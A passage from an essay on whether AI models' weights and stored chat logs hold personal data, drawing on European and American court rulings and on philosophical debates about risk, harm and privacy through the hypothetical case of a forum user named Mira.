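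The inference still seems reasonable. If a model with no access to the web answers a simple request with a whole verse of a song, the verse must have come from the model itself. The Munich court spelled this out in a later case against the music generator Suno. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, Suno complained that GEMA had provoked the outputs, and the court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model towards a particular melody. The court ruled out both steering and chance, so it accepted a single output per song as proof. It held that fixing a work in probability values is a reproduction "in any form", the wording of EU copyright law.

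The High Court in London had reached the opposite result a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. The TechnoLlama blog post *Persistence of memorization* points out that arguments of this kind assume a model is something like a storage device that delivers copies to everyone who downloads it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that Stable Diffusion didn't store Getty's photographs and never had, so it wasn't an infringing copy. Getty got permission to appeal.

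The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The model in the Munich case produced the lyrics on request, whereas the London case concerned an image model far too small to hold more than a tiny fraction of its training set. Both rulings are consistent with the view that a model contains what people can extract from it. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take roughly this view and to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They call that outcome unsatisfying as policy.

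The EU's Court of Justice has its first case about generative AI, which the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice the judges don't have to follow, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) devotes a section to the trained model itself. But that section belongs to the part on training, which he considers hypothetical in this case, and he warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional. A press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), adds that he regards training on protected works as generally permitted under an exception for text and data mining.

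If he is right about the exception, deciding that a model contains a work doesn't settle whether anyone has infringed copyright. Similarly, a developer doesn't necessarily break data protection law by holding Mira's data, since it may have a legal basis for doing so.

Copyright is also a poor guide to Mira's case because it protects the way someone expressed a fact, not the fact itself. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the article at the centre of the dispute, about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary added a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned, and Szpunar thought the summary probably didn't infringe. If a model entirely paraphrased Mira's post, she might have no copyright claim, but its output would still reveal that she was ill. If the output also falsely attributed a second illness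 to her, she would have a further complaint under data protection law.

### Complaints about ChatGPT

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought complaints about invented facts. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the man.

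A second complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, was much more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely told him he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children. The answer also included correct details, including his home town and the number of children he had. A later version of ChatGPT could search the web and stopped repeating the story. noyb argued that the change wasn't enough, because the false information might remain inside the system.

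The complaints show why people want more than a filter, but neither is a good test of whether weights hold personal data. Nobody had written that Holmen killed his children, so the model probably hadn't memorised it. It more likely composed the story as it answered, from real details and a familiar kind of news report. If so, there was no stored sentence to erase, and Hamburg's approach, which gives people rights over outputs, would cover his main grievance. The model may well have retained the correct details, though, or taken them from what he typed.

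Italy's case against OpenAI also leaves the question open. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying a proper legal basis, had told people too little about this use, had failed to report a data breach and had lacked adequate age checks. OpenAI contested the fine in court in Rome. The findings were about how the company collected and handled data, so a court could uphold or reject them all without deciding whether the model's weights contain personal data.

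### Whether blocking is erasure

Suppose Mira's number is in the model's weights and she has a right to have it erased, but the developer offers to block the model from outputting it instead. The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so the developer can at least argue that blocking counts.

A developer's best precedent for keeping personal data that a chatbot never reveals is the "right to be forgotten". In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Google had to stop showing certain links when people searched for a Spanish man's name. The links led to old newspaper notices about an auction of his property to pay debts. The newspaper could leave the notices online, and Google could still show them in answer to other searches. The developer might say that if a search engine only had to hide a page from searches for a name, a chatbot should only have to stay silent about Mira.

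But the comparison assumes that disclosure is the whole problem. The man complained that anyone who searched his name got a profile of him that included an old debt, and removing the link fixed that. Mira's complaint is that the developer has her number, which remains true even if the model never reveals it.

The GDPR's right to *restriction*, which is separate from the right to erasure, also counts against the developer. Under this right, a company keeps the data in storage but marks it to limit future use. A person can choose restriction instead of erasure when, for instance, the company has processed her data unlawfully but she wants the evidence kept. If blocking were already a form of erasure, it is hard to see what the right to restriction would be for.

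The EDPB's test leads to the same conclusion. An authority has to consider whether personal data could be extracted directly from the model as well as obtained through queries, and the EDPB notes that controls on outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction.

Erasure needn't mean retraining from scratch, however. In 2018 Austria's authority accepted that a company could comply with an erasure request by anonymising the data, so that nobody could connect it with the person without disproportionate effort. Together with the EDPB's test, this suggests a workable standard for weights, under which the developer has erased Mira's number once the chance of extracting it by any means people are reasonably likely to use is insignificant. Unlearning could meet this standard even if a faint trace remained, but not if a short round of retraining could undo it.

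### The baptism register in Ghent

The closest parallel outside AI is a dispute over a baptism register. A Belgian man who had left the Catholic Church asked the diocese of Ghent to remove him from its register. The Church usually keeps the entry and notes in the margin that the person has left. He complained to the Belgian data protection authority, which sided with him in 2023. The diocese went to court in Brussels, and that court referred questions to the Court of Justice (Case C-12/25). An Advocate General gave an opinion in the case in 2026.

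His complaint is more purely about possession than most. He didn't want an institution he had left to keep him in its baptism register. The entry is accurate and contains nothing that would embarrass most people, and few people ever open an old register.

The Church answers that it needs to know who has been baptised, including people who leave and later return, because it holds that a person can be baptised only once. France's highest administrative court accepted this reason in a similar case in 2024. Limited access also helped to justify keeping the records, since the court gave weight to the French Church's registers being on paper, in a closed place and not open to the public.

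The Ghent case bears most directly on what erasure means, because a line through the man's entry did not count as erasure if the words underneath remained legible. A filter on a chatbot is much like that line. It keeps personal data from people who use the chatbot in the ordinary way, but leaves the data in place for anyone who can examine the model itself. The record that a filter may need to block Mira's number is like the margin note, which added another fact about the man to the page he wanted to leave.

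The parallel has limits. A priest can ink out one entry without damaging the next, but a developer may not know which weights to change. The Church wants the man's name for its own sake, while the developer has no use for Mira's number. Her case for erasure is stronger than his in that respect, though erasure would be far harder for the developer than for the Church.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Two of the changes would directly affect how the GDPR treats a model's weights.

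One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal data for a company with no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. The Court of Justice had already moved some way in this direction in September 2025, when it held that data with the names replaced by codes isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't reverse the codes. Under the proposal, whether a model contains personal data would depend more on who holds it. A small firm that downloaded the weights might have a better argument that it holds no personal data about Mira, while the developer, with the training set on its own servers, would find that harder to argue. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. noyb also opposed it, arguing that it would let companies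 escape the GDPR too easily.

The other change concerns sensitive data, such as Mira's illness, that ends up in a training set or a model despite efforts to keep it out. A developer that found such data would have to remove it. But if removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead protect the data from being used to produce outputs or from reaching other people.

That clause would make European law distinguish removal from suppression, and permit suppression where removal is too expensive. Removal from large models nearly always is, so suppression could easily become the normal practice. An access theorist would have little objection, provided the protection worked. On the possession-based view, Mira would still be wronged, as the man in Ghent would have been if a court had told him that crossing out his name was enough because removing it was too expensive.

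The Commission also wants to write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and that people have an unconditional right to object. Mira could use that right to keep her post out of the next model, if she knew the developer had the post. None of these changes can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

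## Whether undisclosed possession is a harm

European law requires a developer to justify holding Mira's data. But harming her would require setting back her interests, and a developer can owe her a justification without having done that.

Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, gives each side of the old dispute about what privacy is its own term, which lets us ask about harm without settling the dispute. People lose "control privacy" once someone else has their data, and "access privacy" only when someone reads it. On these terms, Mira has lost control privacy but not access privacy, and the remaining question is whether this leaves her worse off. Königs thinks that by itself it doesn't, because control privacy matters only while someone might read or misuse the data. Three arguments that holding the data does harm Mira are based on risk, insecurity and power.

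### Risk

1. By holding Mira's data, a developer makes it more likely that someone will learn it or misuse it.
2. If someone did, that would set back her interests.
3. Making a setback more likely is already a harm.
4. Therefore, the developer harms Mira by holding her data.

Holding data usually raises the risk, because a company can lose control of data it never meant to disclose. Brookman and Hans's *Why Collection Matters* lists several ways this happens. Hackers steal the data, governments demand it and employees look at it out of curiosity. One Google engineer spied on the contact lists, chats and call logs of several minors. Any of this could happen to Mira's log. Her number in the weights is safer because it is much harder to find.

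Macnish adds that whoever takes control of someone's information often has a motive to expose it. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, he borrows a table from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Wolff asks who is harmed if a risky decision goes badly, who benefits and who decides. The letters in the table stand for different people, and most of the examples are Macnish's or Wolff's.

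| Who pays | Who benefits | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Someone with no dependants gambles with their own money |
| A | A | B | A legislator who doesn't ride makes motorcyclists wear helmets |
| A | B | A | A firefighter enters a burning tower to save the people inside |
| A | B | B | Bankers take risks with other people's money before the 2008 crash |
| A | B | C | A judge settles a dispute between two people |

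When Mira posted her number, she was in the top row because she made the decision, hoped to hear from other patients, and would have had to deal with any unpleasant calls. Training the model on her post put her in the position of the bankers' customers. The developer decided to use the post and benefits from the model, but she is still the one harmed if her number gets out. Macnish considers this arrangement very worrying ethically, because the person deciding has a strong incentive to take the risk.

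Macnish imagines a stranger who finds a celebrity's diary and can sell it to the newspapers. The developer, though, is more likely to be tempted to do nothing, since nobody would pay much for Mira's number and a leak would embarrass the developer. Removing the number would cost it money and benefit only Mira, so a developer that thought only of itself would leave the number where it was. Fines make the developer pay for some of the harm a leak does, but only if someone discovers the leak.

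The memory version is different because Mira benefits from the notes. If she turned on the setting for health information, she also made the decision, so her case is again close to the top row, except that the provider still decides how well to guard the notes. If she deletes a conversation and the provider keeps its copy, she no longer benefits from it or has any say, so she is again in the same position as the bankers' customers.

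The table explains why a developer shouldn't be free to risk revealing Mira's number as it likes, but it doesn't establish that she has lost anything if the number is never revealed.

### When the risk comes to nothing

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, she never does it again, and the housemate sleeps through it. Nearly everyone would say that she did something terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether she harmed her housemate.

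Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they don't want, so imposing one sets back that interest and leaves them worse off. Finkelstein also argues that we prefer not to face a chance of being hurt, and that having a preference thwarted is bad for us. On this view, if Mira would prefer the model not to retain her number, she is worse off as soon as it does.

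The legal philosopher Stephen Perry disagrees, arguing that imposing a risk of physical harm is not in itself a form of harm. One of his objections, as Bowen reports it, is that people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one. Bowen doesn't find this very damaging, since it implies only that a risk doesn't harm those who don't mind it. A related objection is based on what people would want if they knew all the facts. Someone who knew that the gun wouldn't fire would have no reason to mind the risk. Bowen replies that we can ask what a well-informed person would want before the outcome is known.

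Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, thinks we should judge harm by comparing people with how they were before, rather than with how they would otherwise have been. Perry discusses an American case in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire left the owner worse off than he would otherwise have been, but he was worse off than before, so on Perry's account whoever lit one of them harmed him. Similarly, if a stranger gets Mira's number from one developer's model, that developer can't excuse itself by saying that three rivals scraped the same forum and her number would be at risk anyway. But if nobody ever gets the number, Mira is in much the same state as before, unless being at risk counts as a change for the worse.

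Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk of harm is not itself a harm. Rowe imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that points at a man on a park bench. The gun fires if ball 13 comes up. A perfect predictor, who knows every cause at work, could tell whether it will. If it won't, someone who knew this and was looking after the man's interests would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the risk itself doesn't make the man worse off, since he will either be shot or be left exactly as he was.

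Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that this example involves no risk. Stefánsson takes the probability of an event to be the best judgement anyone could make given all the relevant facts, so if a perfect predictor can be certain that ball 13 won't come up, the probability that it will is zero. Where nobody could be certain, the probability depends on facts about the world, as a temperature does, and the risk can set back someone's interest in safety whether or not they know about it. Stefánsson's example is a woman with a dangerous heart condition that she never discovers and that never affects her.

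The view is more attractive in the case of the heart condition than in Mira's. The woman can't safely run a marathon, so her condition limits what she can do even if she never tries. A number that nobody extracts limits Mira much less. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose view Rowe also discusses, thinks a risk harms people by taking away safe options, as a trap on a path does even if nobody walks there. Mira has arguably lost one such option, because deleting her post is no longer enough to withdraw her number. But if the number never comes out, deleting the post still achieves everything she wanted from it.

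The dominant view is still that exposure to a risk isn't a harm, although Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has recently argued that unwanted risks can harm people. Even if Finkelstein and Stefánsson are right, a smaller risk would presumably be a smaller harm, and Mira's one-in-a-million risk would be a tiny one. But Perry and Rowe seem to have the stronger argument. The risk gives the developer a good reason to remove the number, but if the danger passes, Mira was lucky and hasn't been harmed, even slightly.

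### Insecurity

The argument from insecurity looks for a harm that has already happened.

1. People who know that someone holds their personal data feel less secure and act less freely.
2. Feeling less secure and acting less freely set back their interests.
3. Therefore, whoever holds the data harms them.

Macnish supports it with another version of his lost diary example, in which he is a public figure with something to hide. In the first case, the stranger reads the diary out of curiosity, returns it and never tells anyone. He has lost privacy, but nothing else happens to him. In the second, a phone call interrupts the stranger before she opens the diary. She sees the look on his face, guesses that it contains a scandal and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He has lost no privacy, but he is being blackmailed. Macnish thinks the blackmail is worse for him than the secret reading, and that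 seems right.

The threat works because the stranger has had the diary for half an hour. If someone at the next table who had never held the diary made the same demand, its owner would have no reason to believe her. Merely possessing a record can therefore give someone the means to do serious harm, but the stranger still has to make the threat. If she had handed the diary back with a smile, the owner would have worried for a minute and then felt relieved.

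Macnish compares this with the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed around a central watchtower. The prisoners can't see whether the guard is looking, so they behave as if he always is. Similarly, citizens who think the government may have read their messages might stay away from a lawful demonstration. Brookman and Hans add that a company's safeguards do little to calm such fears, because users can't see the safeguards. If Mira stops asking an assistant about her symptoms because she knows it keeps logs, she loses advice that might have helped her, even if no employee would ever have read the logs.

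However, this harm depends on what people believe. A developer that holds data in complete secrecy, as in the weights version, causes no insecurity. But if a newspaper wrongly reported that a model could recite the phone number of everyone on the forum, Mira would be as worried as if the report were true.

The false rumour is the less serious problem. Someone who breaks another person's leg by pushing them is responsible for the injury, even though a fall could have caused the same one. Likewise, if Mira is afraid because a company holds her data, the company may be responsible for her fear, even though a careless journalist could have caused the same fear when no one held any data. The more serious problem is that secret possession makes nobody afraid, so there is no fear for the holder to be responsible for.

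If the harm comes from Mira's knowing that a model has her number, it also follows that the email telling her so is what hurts her, and that a developer that wanted to spare her should never send it. Yet hardly anyone who objects to companies keeping data would want them to be more secretive about it. An objector might say that the email upsets Mira because she already has something to be upset about. That may be true, but then the objector has to explain what, other than her being upset, makes it bad for the model to have her number.

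### Power

One answer is that the developer has power over Mira whether she knows it or not.

1. Someone who holds Mira's data can use it against her whenever they choose.
2. Being in someone else's power sets back a person's interests, even if the other person never uses that power.
3. Therefore, whoever holds her data harms her.

The idea of domination comes from Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which is also the model for republican control over information. In Pettit's account, one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. In 2015 the legal scholar Andrew Roberts applied this to privacy, arguing that those who obtain information about people can gain dominating power over them, and that this is a large part of why privacy is valuable.

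This explains why a secret police file seems bad even if its subject dies happy without hearing of it. It also explains why the file seems worse than a rumour that one exists, since the rumour gives nobody any power.

But people always have the power to hurt one another. Any driver who passes Mira could swerve onto the pavement, and any neighbour could poison her cat. The philosopher Thomas Simpson went further in 2017, arguing that a large enough group could always join together against any one person, so by Pettit's standard nobody can ever be free. If merely being able to hurt someone were a harm, nearly everyone would be harming nearly everyone else.

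Pettit can reply that this power is not arbitrary when there are effective checks on it. A driver who swerves at Mira, for example, will probably go to prison. This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion. If checks can remove the power without removing the data, then Mira is harmed because the holder is unaccountable, not because it holds the data.

A promise in a privacy policy is a weak check if the company can rewrite the policy, and it may offer little protection once the company changes hands. In 2000 the online toy shop Toysmart went out of business and tried to sell the customer data it had promised never to share. Brookman and Hans think that a company's own rules can fully prevent only the uses that the company would choose to prevent, and only for as long as it keeps the rules. Better checks come from outside the company. The law could forbid new uses without consent, require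 a record of every time an employee opens a log, and let an inspector examine those records. Still, no rule can guarantee that hackers stay out, and a court can override a company's promises, as one did when it made OpenAI preserve deleted chats. Pettit might not call that arbitrary, since a court has to follow procedures and give reasons, but a secret demand from an intelligence agency would be harder to defend.

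Technical limits can go further than legal ones. If only Mira has the key to her encrypted notes, the provider can't read them or hand over a readable copy. But an assistant can't use notes it can't decrypt, so the provider's computers have to decrypt them during a conversation. Special hardware can shield the text from the staff while the model works on it, but Mira then has to trust the hardware. Deletion is simpler and removes the power along with the data. Brookman and Hans consider it almost certainly the most effective protection a company can offer.

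The argument from power applies much better to logs than to weights. Pettit says the capacity to interfere must be more or less ready to use, not one that somebody has yet to develop. An employee can already open Mira's log. If her number is only in the weights, the developer doesn't know that the model contains it, or that she exists, so it can't decide to use the number against her. It could acquire that power by searching for her, as a neighbour could acquire power over her by buying poison. If the developer publishes the weights, no law can get all the copies back, but the people who download them are no more ready to use the number against Mira than the developer was.

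### What courts have counted as damage

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the US Supreme Court considered whether people could claim damages for false records that nobody outside a company had seen. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared only first and last names with the government's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business, and added an alert to the files of people whose names matched. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of an alert. He sued on behalf of himself and others with alerts in their files. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, or over $7,000 each, and an appeal court later reduced the award.

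Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent third parties credit reports on only 1,853 of the group's 8,185 members during the period in question (Nixon Peabody, 2021). In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete injury from the false alerts and couldn't claim damages for the alerts in federal court. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) summarises the rule as requiring more than a risk of harm "that never materializes".

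Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the unsent alerts to a defamatory letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer. He also observed that the 6,332 people hadn't shown that they knew about the alerts, so they couldn't say that the risk had frightened them. He accepted that a person facing a serious and imminent risk could seek a court order to stop it. This is close to Perry's view that a danger can be worth preventing without being a loss in itself.

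Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the court's three liberals. He argued that Congress had given each consumer a right to have the company take care that their file was accurate, and that violating a private right had traditionally been enough for a lawsuit. He also thought the risk was large, because TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the files in seven months. At that rate, it would have sent out the files of about half the group within 19 months if the alerts had stayed in place. In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it was not speculative to think a company that sells credit reports would sell these ones.

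Kagan's point is strong when applied to TransUnion, but it doesn't help Mira's case much. TransUnion kept its files to sell their contents, while an AI developer doesn't want to give out her number. Her data is also accurate, so the comparison with defamation fits her case less well. American law recognises intrusion on someone's private affairs as an injury even if the intruder tells nobody, but collecting a post from an open forum would rarely qualify.

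The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach to stored data in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). British police had taken fingerprints and DNA from S., an eleven-year-old boy charged with attempted robbery, and from Michael Marper, charged with harassing his partner. A court acquitted S. and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper, but the police kept the samples. The judges held unanimously that this violated the right to respect for private life, relying on the principle from *Amann* that storage alone can interfere with this right. It made no difference to them that a DNA profile is in a coded form that only a computer can read and few people can interpret, which could also be said of a model's weights.

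The judgment doesn't treat all storage alike, however. According to the passage quoted in the case summary *S v The United Kingdom; Marper v The United Kingdom*, the court considers the context, the nature of the records, how the authorities use them and "the results that may be obtained". Cell samples contain a great deal about a person's health and relatives, and the judges worried about what future science might find in them, so the risk of later use was part of their reasoning. They required the state to justify keeping the samples, but they awarded S. and Marper no money for distress and held that the finding of a violation was enough. The ruling therefore conflicts less with *TransUnion* than it seems to.

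The GDPR allows compensation for "non-material damage", and European courts sometimes award it. The case closest to undisclosed possession came from Austria, where the postal company had estimated which political parties people were likely to favour. One man was upset and offended to learn which party it had linked him to, although the company hadn't passed this on to anyone. In May 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that breaking the GDPR isn't damage in itself, but that damage needn't be serious to qualify for compensation. The man therefore still had to show that being upset had actually harmed him.

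In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as damage if a national court finds it well founded. Hackers in that case had published tax data on millions of Bulgarians. A month later it ruled on a German case that resembles Macnish's coffee shop story. A shop had handed a customer's papers, including his bank details and income, to another customer by mistake, and staff recovered them within half an hour. The Court held that if the other customer clearly hadn't learned what was in the papers, the first customer's fear that someone might have copied them wasn't damage.

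German courts have been more willing to treat loss of control as damage. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a leak in which strangers had matched phone numbers to Facebook profiles and published data on about 533 million users. It held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage, without misuse or proven fear, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate compensation. In February 2025 it found damage where a federal employer had let state government staff manage a civil servant's personnel file, although those staff were bound to secrecy. But two weeks earlier it had refused compensation to a man who had received a single unwanted marketing email and feared more. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that fear and annoyance can count as damage if the person proves that they felt them and that the breach caused them.

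In the cases where loss of control was enough, someone had received or published data that they shouldn't have. Mira could say the same about the developer that scraped the forum. A German court might agree that she lost control then, but it might also find that she had already given up much of it by posting her number where anyone could read it. If she won €100, it would be because the developer obtained the number, and it's not clear that she would be owed more for each year the number stayed in the weights.

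### A copy destroyed unread

Suppose the developer backs up the model trained on Mira's post, encrypts the backup and locks it in a vault. A year later, the developer destroys the backup. Nobody has ever run it, and Mira never hears of it.

Königs discusses a similar case on a much larger scale. He imagines a state that collects data on all its citizens but has such good safeguards that there is no risk of anyone looking at the data improperly or misusing it, now or later. He can find nothing to object to. He admits that he still feels uneasy about it, but attributes this to our experience with real surveillance, which is never so safe.

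If the vault was as secure as that, the argument from risk doesn't apply, and Stefánsson would agree, since a risk that the best-informed observer could rule out isn't a risk. If a thief could have broken in but didn't, Stefánsson could say the backup harmed Mira slightly for a year, while Rowe would say it didn't. The argument from insecurity fails in either case, because Mira didn't know about the backup. If somebody told her about it afterwards, she might be annoyed, but she could hardly be afraid of something that no longer existed.

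The developer's power over her depends on whether it kept the key. If it threw the key away on the first day, it couldn't have used the backup against anyone, but it also didn't have her number in a readable form, so this isn't really a case of possession. If the key was in the office safe, the developer possessed whatever the model retained and could have opened the backup any day that year. It would still have had to find the right prompt, so the argument from power is stronger if the vault contained her log instead.

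Even with the log, it is hard to say how the year left Mira worse off. A slave has to live around even a kind master, because he may need permission for anything he does. But Mira needed nothing from the developer, and her choices and their results were the same as they would have been without the backup. Since the developer didn't leave her any worse off, any complaint she has must be about how it treated her.

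## Whether holding can wrong someone without harming them

In a 2006 article, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagined a man who lets himself into your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, and he brings his own sheets and wears a hairnet. You never find out, and your life is no worse for it. Ripstein thinks the man has still wronged you, because he used your bed without your permission.

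If Ripstein is right, the developer could have wronged Mira without leaving her worse off, but she still has to show that holding her data is enough like napping in her bed.

### Trespass without damage

Courts have long taken Ripstein's view of land. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* includes *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an American case from 1835. A man had entered someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, so the trial judge told the jury this wasn't a trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the extent of the injury affects only the damages.

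Ripstein explains such cases by appealing to people's authority over their bodies and property. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, quotes him as holding that your decisions about them stand "simply because of your say-so", so the nap would have been fine if you had agreed to it. Gardner replies that this authority still needs a justification, since people can use it badly, for instance by leaving good homes empty. He suggests that private property might be justified because it leads to less waste and cruelty overall than other systems would.

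Authority over facts is harder to justify in this way. Two farmers can't plant different crops in the same field, so someone has to decide. But any number of people can have and use the same information, as Mainz (2022) points out in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. And if everyone had authority over every fact about themselves, nobody could warn a friend about a swindler without the swindler's permission. So Mira probably doesn't have the same authority over the fact of her illness as she has over her bed. She may still have authority over narrower matters, such as whether people may open her letters or watch her through her window.

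### The perfect voyeur

A voyeur is a closer comparison than an intruder, because he takes only information. *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (Doyle, 2009) considers covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers and the voyeur never makes public. Doyle rejects three other philosophers' accounts of what is wrong with it and concludes that nothing is. He would severely punish voyeurism that is discovered, because it can then do grave harm. But he admits that many people have a stubborn intuition that even perfect voyeurism is wrong.

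That intuition deserves more weight than Doyle gives it. In *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong*, Draeger (2011) calls voyeurism "something of a moral misdemeanor" and lists deceit and harmful consequences among its troubling features. A perfect voyeur avoids the harmful consequences, but he still deceives the woman because he relies on her belief that she is alone. It is also hard to see why the absence of harm should excuse the voyeur if it doesn't excuse the man in your bed.

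Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, offer a fuller explanation. They distinguish people's interest in security, which is that others not use information to harm them, from their interest in privacy itself. People care how others see them, and they show different sides of themselves to different people. A perfect voyeur doesn't threaten the woman's security, but he sees a side of her that she hadn't chosen to show him.

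This is a good account of what is wrong with voyeurism, but it doesn't show that holding Mira's data wrongs her. If nobody reads her post in the training data or extracts her number from the weights, nobody sees any side of her.

### Entry or looking

Whether the voyeur's case applies to unread data depends on whether he does wrong by looking or by crossing a boundary to look. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt discuss Adam Moore's case of someone who uses an X-ray device to look into your safe but has no short-term memory, so he immediately forgets what he sees. Moore thinks this person has violated your right to privacy by crossing a boundary, even though he remembers nothing.

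In the opposite case, a voyeur hides a camera in a woman's bedroom, records her for a month and dies before watching any of the footage. Nobody else sees it either, but he has clearly wronged her. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, can explain this, because he thinks violations of the right to privacy characteristically involve inquiry and so can occur without any loss of privacy. The man hid the camera as part of an inquiry, even though he died before finishing it.

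So someone can be wronged even if nobody looks. But both cases involve someone who set out to see what he had no right to see, whereas the developer didn't train its model to find out about Mira. To learn whether storage alone can be wrong, we need a case in which nobody pries.

Suppose a man puts a camera in his garden to film foxes. A storm turns it towards his neighbour's bedroom, and it records her for a week. When he plays back the recording, he sees her window in the first frame and stops. He has done nothing wrong so far. But suppose he tells her, she asks him to delete the recording, and he puts it in a drawer instead because he can't be bothered.

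Most people would think he was now wronging her. They might partly be suspicious, since a man who keeps such a film may be planning to watch it. But even if she knew he never would, she could object that he had put a minute of his own time ahead of her wish that no film of her bedroom should exist. He seems to wrong her by holding information about her, even though he doesn't harm her and no one accesses it. But this depends on her having asked and on his having no good reason to refuse.

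### Taking and keeping

Philosophers have written much more about taking information than about keeping it. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) lists acts usually regarded as violating privacy: acquiring evidence about someone in certain ways, passing it on, and misleading people into revealing themselves, for example by hiding in a bush while they talk. Keeping information isn't on the list, though Munch doesn't claim that the list is complete. Elliott and Soifer likewise distinguish "lost" from "violated" privacy by how the other person got the information. On their account, someone who innocently reads a windblown page of a diary hasn't violated anyone's privacy. Neither Munch's list nor this distinction settles what that person should do with the page afterwards.

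What someone who holds personal information should do with it depends partly on how he got it. Stolen information is the easiest case. A thief who photographs a diary and puts it back hasn't deprived the owner of anything, but he ought to destroy the photographs, and he continues to wrong her until he does. Someone who buys the photographs without knowing where they came from isn't to blame at first, but once he finds out, he has no better claim to keep them than the thief had.

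Someone who holds confided information has permission to hold it, but usually only for a particular purpose. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, describe a man who gives his neighbour a key to water the flowers. If the neighbour also uses the swimming pool, he violates the owner's rights, even though the owner gave him the key. One could add that if the owner asks for the key back and the neighbour secretly keeps a copy, he wrongs the owner even if he never uses it. Mira's notes in the memory version are similar to the key. The provider does nothing wrong by keeping them while she wants an assistant that remembers her illness, but her permission ends when she deletes them.

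Published information is more disputed. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people can waive their right to privacy without meaning to, for instance by absent-mindedly leaving a private picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson think that waiving a right has to be intentional. A driver who leaves the keys in the car doesn't give up the car, and someone who sends a salacious email to the wrong address doesn't give the recipient permission to read it. In *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, Hanin (2022) raises the harder case of someone who repeatedly sends sensitive emails to mistyped addresses and never checks the address. Someone that careless may forfeit the right without waiving it.

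Mira posted her number because she wanted calls, so she wasn't careless. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, whether she waived her right over what she wrote depends on what she meant to make public. If she knew that anyone could read the forum, she seems to have waived it, but if she thought that only other patients could read the forum, she kept her right against everyone else.

### Inferred data

Mainz argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He calls this the Inference Principle. In his example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, learns that owners of such trucks tend to vote Republican, and correctly concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones wanted to keep his politics private, but Mainz thinks Tim hasn't violated his rights. He borrows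 the reasoning from Robert Nozick's theory of property, on which a distribution of goods is just if it came about from a just starting point by just steps.

Rumbold and Wilson disagree. They think people keep their right over anything they didn't know others could infer and wouldn't have wanted to make public. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would therefore infringe a woman's right just by trying to deduce her genetic disorder from the stories she tells at a party. Mainz replies that if Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, their view would also require him to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck.

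The case of Tim with his fingers in his ears is a good objection, but Mainz's principle has a difficult case of its own. In *Voyeurism and lustful fantasies*, Pruss (2012) compares goggles that see through people's clothes with computerised goggles that infer quite accurately what is underneath from how the clothes hang. He asks whether the second pair is much different morally. On Mainz's principle it is, because the computerised goggles only draw a conclusion from how a woman's clothes hang, which everyone in the street can see, but that difference would hardly reassure her.

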